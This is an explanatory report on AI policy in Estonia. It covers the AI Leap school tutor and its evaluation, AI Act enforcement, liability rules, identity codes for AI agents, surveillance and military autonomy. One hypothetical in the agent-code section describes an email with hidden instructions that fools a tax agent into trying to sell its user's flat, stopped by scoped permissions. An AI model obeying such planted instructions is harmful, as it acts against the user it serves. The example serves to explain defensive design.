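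Teachers took up their accounts faster. The share who had activated them rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, and weekly users rose from 1,456 to 3,523. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 71% of 4,900 teachers is about 3,480, fewer than the reported number of weekly users. Apolitical, which states that AI helped write its case study, may have used figures with different bases, or the weekly count may include teachers with both ChatGPT and Gemini twice.

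In a spring 2026 survey of the teacher programme, 95% of nearly 800 respondents had used AI at work. Most used ChatGPT, and a third used Gemini. In the earlier survey, 47% had never used it. Comparing the two results may overstate the change, because the 2026 respondents were probably keener than average and the 95% includes anyone who had used a tool even once.

Smaller studies give a better idea of what happens in schools. For Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme who initially distrusted AI interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools between February and April. The biggest surprise was how much the schools differed. In some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to show how common this is, but the interviews suggest that formally equal access has not led to equal use. Visak has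 also conceded that the learning groups did not go as hoped in some upper secondary schools.

Between March and May, AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 students in 18 schools. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026), the students most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, and they wanted clear agreements on its use. They also thought that problems with AI often reflected existing problems in school culture. The students who tested Iti in autumn 2025 liked being asked questions instead of getting finished answers, though some worried about AI's environmental impact. This feedback is useful to the designers but does not measure learning.

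### Does Iti help students learn?

The AI Leap programme's effect on learning is not yet known. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised controlled trial, and its organisers expected findings in 2026. By early December they had published no causal result on learning in Estonian schools.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a plan to measure the effect on nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Software picks out "learning moments" in anonymised chats, and automatic graders score whether the student achieved their goal and whether the model behaved like a good tutor. Other graders track the same student over time, for example to see whether they persist with hard tasks. Students also take standardised tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory before, during and after the period.

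The tests matter most, because a student can have good conversations with a tutor and remember little afterwards. They also check a system that OpenAI helped design to judge its own product. It is less clear what the comparison group gets, since Iti became available to all the students in January. The researchers could compare different versions of it, or schools that started at different times. If only a fifth of students use Iti each week, the trial could also miss a real benefit to them by averaging results over everyone who had access.

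The closest causal evidence comes from a separate OpenAI trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that also guides students with questions. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics in sessions of about 40 minutes. A control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries, while two other groups were offered different versions of study mode. In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, regardless of how much they used it. In neuroscience, there was no distinguishable difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The trial shows that a chatbot that asks questions can help college students prepare for an exam in at least one subject, but it did not test the effects over a year of schoolwork in Estonia.

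By contrast, a University of Tartu study of 231 students in a programming course found that more frequent AI use correlated with weaker results, according to Research in Estonia's *AI may hinder students' performance* (2025). The study used a questionnaire and did not establish cause, as struggling students may ask for help more often. The course was also unrelated to Iti.

The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. In the experiments it covers, students learned more when they worked with AI's answers and added their own understanding, and could learn less when they copied the answers. AI Leap's designers hope that Iti's questions will push students to work with the answers instead of copying them.

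### The twelve risks and the programme's answers

The AI Leap Foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks. Margit Sutrop and Katrin Laas-Mikko led the work from January to June 2026, with experts in security, law and media. They studied documents, interviewed key people in the programme, and assessed the causes and consequences of each risk. The summary on AI Leap's website lists twelve:

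| Area | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Education | The programme may not support the goals of Estonian education; cheating may make assessment unreliable; teachers may lose their leading role and their bond with students; workload and constant change may wear teachers out; schools may lack the means to meet their legal duties |
| Society | The app may fit Estonian language, culture and teaching materials poorly; a foreign provider's app may pass on values that conflict with Estonia's; students may treat AI as a person and withdraw from other people |
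| Technology and governance | Data may leak or reach the wrong people; a supplier may raise its prices; the service may fail; an app built in Estonia may be worse and less secure than a foreign one |

The experts describe these harms only as possibilities. Their first recommendation is to judge Iti by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development and teachers' professional work. They also want AI Leap to be more than an app, and they call for regular checks on its effects, including on equality between students and on the Estonian language.

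Dependence on the tool is a serious worry, though it is not a separate item in the list and presumably falls under the first. The Innovator reported that in experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands, some pupils relied so much on a language model that, once it was gone, they did worse than classmates who had never used one. AI Leap's response is to train students to direct their own learning, using questions from Iti. Kallas adds that a ban would be worse, because students would use AI anyway and without guidance. She is probably right about that, given how many already did in 2024. But students can still get a finished essay from ordinary ChatGPT, so this approach works only for those who choose the more demanding tool.

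On cheating, Kallas told Politico that trying to detect AI-assisted work is "the wrong fight". She redesigned her own university assignments after noticing that students were outsourcing them. Visak asks why homework still matters if two thirds of a class can get the answers from AI. The foundation is working with the ministry and universities to change how future teachers are trained. These are sensible long-term changes, but students are still asking for clear rules. Redesigning assignments also takes time, and the ethics centre lists teachers' workload as a separate risk.

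The concern about reliance on foreign suppliers is harder to answer. In the Estonian Human Development Report (2026), Kaido Kikkas and Riin Saadjärv urge schools to prefer domestic solutions and avoid getting locked in to one vendor. AI Leap points to its data terms. It also says, in the press release *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026), that it works with the Institute of the Estonian Language to check how well models fit Estonian language and culture. Teachers can switch between ChatGPT and Gemini, but students cannot, because Iti runs on ChatGPT Edu. Estonian researchers have adapted open models to Estonian, but the last risk in the table is a reason not to switch to a domestic app too quickly.

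Private partners cover half the cost. This reduces the state's bill but does not limit what a supplier can charge, and the number of users is growing. If the partners left or OpenAI raised its price, the ministry would have to find the money or take away a tool that schools had built lessons around.

### Who shaped the programme

Bardone and Forsler have a different objection, which concerns how AI Leap was launched. They interviewed twelve people involved in it, including officials, researchers, consultants and school leaders. The launch was sudden, and the experts who were to carry out the programme came together largely through existing contacts. One participant said that with the start fixed for September, there was no time for gatherings "where everybody could have a chance to say something".

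Most of the experts came from educational psychology, cognitive science and related fields, and a few were technology entrepreneurs. Bardone and Forsler argue that this narrowed what counted as knowledge about learning. Memory, motivation and measurable gains received more attention than relationships in the classroom. But the experts also made the programme more cautious. Some saw themselves as a counterweight to Estonia's long-standing enthusiasm for technology, and one said that using technology wisely requires a scientific approach, which "needs time".

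The two researchers are also sceptical of testing students before and after a period of AI use. They argue that students and teachers are still working out how to use AI, so such tests may miss how habits are changing and who is doing the thinking. They call their findings preliminary, and twelve interviews are a small basis. Their point about habits is a good reason to study more than test scores, as the trial does by following students' chats over several months. It is a weaker argument against testing, because without a comparison group nobody could tell the effect of Iti from that of another year at school. The complaint about haste is more persuasive, because the September deadline was the reason for not consulting more widely, yet students did not get Iti until late January.

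## AI law, identity codes for AI agents, and security policy, 2024–2026

### The AI Act in Estonia

Students had to wait for a change in Estonian law before they could use Iti. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has applied directly in Estonia, in stages, since February 2025, but the Riigikogu still has to give national authorities the power to enforce it. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for benefits. The Unemployment Insurance Fund would have to check whether OTT, its tool for estimating a jobseeker's prospects, counts as high-risk.

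The Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA), which already supervises product safety, is expected to be the lead enforcer. The AI Act assigns financial supervisors to check high-risk AI in banks. For most high-risk systems that police, border guards and courts use, it requires supervision by the data protection authority or an equally independent body. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Nigul (2026), an adviser at Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate, wrote in February that the country had no specific AI legislation in force and had not yet enacted the implementing act. The implementing act does not appear to have passed by early December. Companies therefore have duties under EU law, but the national rules on who can investigate and fine them are unfinished.

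The delay matters less than it might have, because the EU has been changing the timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, the "AI omnibus", that would postpone most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The European Parliament approved its text on 16 June 2026, and six days later a note on the Council of the EU's *Euroopa Parlamendi ja nõukogu määrus, millega muudetakse määruseid (EL) 2024/1689* (2026) put it before the member states for adoption.

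In the meantime, the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs has opened a testbed where organisations can try out AI systems, including high-risk ones, before launch. According to Werner (2026), in *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development*, applicants first have a consultation to establish how risky their system is and which rules apply. Accepted projects get their own test plan, legal advice, help with assessing effects on fundamental rights, a secure data environment and access to powerful computers. From the second half of 2026, some may run supervised, time-limited tests under real conditions. Projects can receive a written report on compliance at the end. Public bodies and small and medium-sized companies pay nothing. The National Audit Office found, among other problems, that agencies had abandoned projects because they did not know what the law allowed.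 The testbed could help with this, though the ministry has yet to show results.

### Who pays for harm

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to go with the AI Act. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's carelessness caused the harm, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because member states and the European Parliament were not close to agreeing. Claims against the user of an AI system therefore still depend on Estonia's Law of Obligations Act.

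The new EU product liability directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer also stays liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or learning under its control.

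If the delivery robot that broke the pedestrian's wrist in Tallinn went on sale after the deadline, this strengthens what used to be her weakest claim. Her position against the grocer who used the robot has not changed. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, which is a large gap for software that files forms and spends money.

### A code for an agent

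An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks in other systems, such as comparing phone contracts or buying a plane ticket. If a service requires a login, the agent usually has to log in as its user, with access to everything the user can reach (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). In Estonia, a single eID gives access to tax records, prescriptions, company filings and bank accounts.

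On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to create identity codes for AI agents. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a user should be able to specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a set limit. The announcement covered agents acting for people, companies and other organisations.

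Estonians already delegate in this way to one another. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has given her, and the tax board offers at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gives these examples in *Built for Delegation* (2026), his personal account of the plan for AI agent identity codes. In the design he describes, a person would request a second code in the same format as the personal code but from a different series, probably starting with 9. A separate register would link this code to its owner, who could let one or many agents use it. Each permission would record who granted it, what it covers and when it ends.

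Suppose Mari, who lives in Tartu, wants an agent to file her income tax return. She gives her agent code permission to read her tax data and submit this year's return, valid until the end of April. The agent logs in with credentials of its own. The tax board's system looks up whose code it is, checks the permission and accepts the return, and its log shows that Mari's agent acted, not Mari. In March someone sends her an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to sell her flat. The agent is fooled and tries, but nobody has given the code any power over property, so the service refuses. (A sale of property in Estonia needs a notary anyway. A bank transfer or a loan application is the likelier target, and the same check would stop it.)

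If the agent claims a deduction that Mari is not entitled to, she is responsible. The code would not make the agent a legal person, and the tax board would presumably treat the return as hers. She might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the product liability directive would not cover penalty interest, so she would depend on a contract that the supplier wrote. It is less clear what happens if a badly built service accepts something outside the permission she gave. Michal said in June that it must be clear who is ultimately responsible, and the law would most need to settle that for this case.

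### From announcement to bill

The October draft was much narrower than the June announcement. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that only individuals could register, with one agent each, and that the government would see how this worked before going further. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, who used to run e-Residency, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. That fits Ilves's account better than it fits the headline on the prime minister's announcement.

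Officials gave other institutions 12 days to comment on the draft. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft, and the only government body that had was the Government Office.

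The most detailed objections came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous in 11 pages of comments. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a login and signing method as strong as an ID card or Smart-ID. If its security were weaker and users gave it broad powers, attackers would target the agent, and the whole system would become less safe.

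Cybernetica developed the technology behind Smart-ID, so it has both expertise and a commercial interest in strong authentication. But Ansper's point is hard to dispute. Ilves writes that the ordinary personal code "is an address, not a lock", and the same would apply to an agent code. In Mari's case, the protection comes from the agent's credentials and the tax board's check of her permission, and a register of codes provides neither. Vahtras reasonably replies that people already give agents their card details. Doing nothing also has risks, but they do not justify a 12-day consultation.

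The government approved a bill on 12 November 2026. According to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), it would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent code. As of early December, the Riigikogu had not passed the bill, and no agent could use a code.

The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is working on how a public service should check an agent's authority. Its project Aruait ("Reason Reserve" in English) runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million. *Reason Reserve / Aruait* separates three things a service must check: what an agent may read, what it may do, and when a person has to approve or sign. Permission for one should not imply permission for the next. Mari's agent might therefore read her data and fill in the return but still have to ask her for a signature. RIA also wants users to be able to withdraw permissions, and wants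 a record of what an agent did and under whose authority. It plans to test one complete service process and has not settled the detailed architecture. If the bill passes soon, people could have codes well before most agencies know how to use them.

### Eesti.ai

The agent codes came from Eesti.ai, an initiative that the government and leading entrepreneurs launched in January 2026 to speed up economic growth through AI. Its advisory council includes Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and is a well-known funder of research on the dangers of AI. Since October Ilves has been responsible for public-sector AI on the council, according to Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026). In April the council started 15 projects, and in June the initiative received an extra €11 million from the state budget.

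In June, most of the projects were still in analysis, market consultation or tender. A training programme that aims to reach 100,000 people in 18 months was the furthest along. Its pilot held 35 workshops in six cities for about 1,200 people, and the organisers wanted 10,000 participants by the end of the year. The council also heard about a public ranking in which the Institute of the Estonian Language scores language models on their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. The institute found that cheaper models often do worse in Estonian.

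To reach the 100,000, the Government Office (also translated as State Chancellery) is looking for a company to build and run a website, minu.eesti.ai, over three years for €10 million. The company would create 1,000 short lessons, arrange workshops and recruit at least 50 trainers, according to Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026). The home page must handle 400,000 visitors at once, more than a quarter of Estonia's population.

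On 22 October the education ministry questioned the need for a new AI training portal, Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026) reported. The ministry pointed to three existing portals, including Juhan, a system for continuing education, and the Digital State Academy, which already offers online courses. It asked whether anyone had compared the cost of extending them with the cost of building a new one, and who would own and pay for the new portal after three years. Duplicated work and unfunded maintenance had held back earlier AI projects. The contract is due to start only at the end of 2026, so the platform will miss roughly the first eight months of an 18-month programme.

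Estonia's government proposed that from 1 May 2026, ministries should consider whether automation or AI could solve a problem before they start drafting a law about it (Lehtmets, 2026, *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process*). They may conclude that it could not. The proposal did not specify how to do the analysis, and its drafters expected it to create more work for officials.

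### Surveillance before legislation

Liberties (2026), a European network of civil liberties groups, criticised Estonian authorities for introducing or expanding surveillance tools in 2025 before the Riigikogu had clearly defined their purpose and safeguards. The police had a nationwide network of number-plate recognition cameras, and state agencies could see people's bank account data through the enforcement register, a debt collection system. Neither practice had a clear legal basis. The chapter on Estonia, to which the Estonian Human Rights Centre contributed, also mentions the Financial Intelligence Unit's plan for a "super-database" and early plans for facial recognition cameras across the country. The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether laws and authorities respect the constitution, warned of a "surveillance society".

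A super-database would be the kind of central store that X-Road was built to avoid. Cameras also collect new data, and a secure data exchange does not limit what they collect.

The government has partly conceded the point. An Interior Ministry memo of May 2025 said the law should cover number-plate recognition. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to extend the data tracker, which shows residents who has looked at their data, from 22 databases to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Justice and Digital Affairs Minister Liisa Pakosta said the tracker had already exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). People under surveillance would find out only after the proceedings had ended. The bill would improve on a voluntary system, but the tracker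 tells people about access after the fact and does not replace a law on when the police may photograph every passing car.

The same chapter criticises a plan to stop funding basic legal advice from 2026 for people on low incomes and offer them a chatbot instead. Around 10,000 people a year had used the service. When the Bar Association asked for more money for legal aid, the ministry said the budget did not allow it. The chatbot is cheap, but someone facing eviction may not know what to ask it. The human rights centre wants such tools only to supplement lawyers.

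### Estonia in EU and international talks

Estonia wants to become the EU leader in developing and using AI, according to a list of EU priorities that Riigikantselei, the Government Office, updated in June 2025. Most of its requests follow from the country's small size. It wants affordable access to European supercomputers for small companies, data centres spread fairly across the EU, and public support for language data and for the infrastructure to build a large European language model. It also wants authors to be paid when developers train models on their work, and an eID that works across borders. In February 2026 the government approved its position on the digital omnibus. Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026) records its support for simplifying EU digital rules and reducing the burden of enforcing them, while Estonia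 is still trying to catch up on enforcement.

In international AI talks, Estonia often acts through the EU. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, but Estonia did not sign it individually. Estonia signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Council of Europe (2026) convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a binding treaty. The EU signed it on behalf of its members in September 2024 and published it in its Official Journal in May 2026.

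### Defence and human control

Neither the convention nor the AI Act covers military AI. Estonia's defence ministry works within NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, which commits the allies to lawful, accountable and traceable use of AI and to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Estonia also endorsed the US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding. In 2018, Estonia and Finland submitted a joint paper to UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper treated autonomy as something that varies by degree and by function, a view under which a vehicle that steers itself raises different questions from one that selects a target.

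The Estonian company Milrem Robotics is best known for THeMIS, a low tracked vehicle about the size of a small car that carries supplies, evacuates the wounded or clears mines. Estonian troops took one to Mali in 2019, and Ukraine has used them since 2022. Software can let the vehicle follow a soldier or drive between set points. Customers can also arm it with a machine gun or missiles, and Milrem says a human operator then decides whether to fire. The operator needs a radio link, and heavy jamming in Ukraine gives armies a strong reason to let machines do more without one. Estonia also has limited control over the company, because EDGE, a defence group owned by the United Arab Emirates, bought a majority stake in 2023.

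Eesti.ai's council has discussed Merepesa, a concept for a sea test area for such technology in the Gulf of Finland and the wider Baltic. It would let developers test drones in the air, on the water and underwater at the same time. Developers now have to organise each open-sea trial themselves, which is slow and expensive.

Tallinn is also home to the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), founded in 2008, a year after large cyberattacks on Estonia. NATO accredits the centre, but the participating countries fund it, and it is not part of the alliance's command structure. It trains specialists, runs the annual exercise Locked Shields, and hosted the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. The centre has published legal research on autonomous cyber tools, which can act faster than a person could approve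 each step. Its publications express their authors' views, not an official CCDCOE or NATO position on human control of weapons. Estonia and the other governments that use such weapons decide how much control a human must keep.
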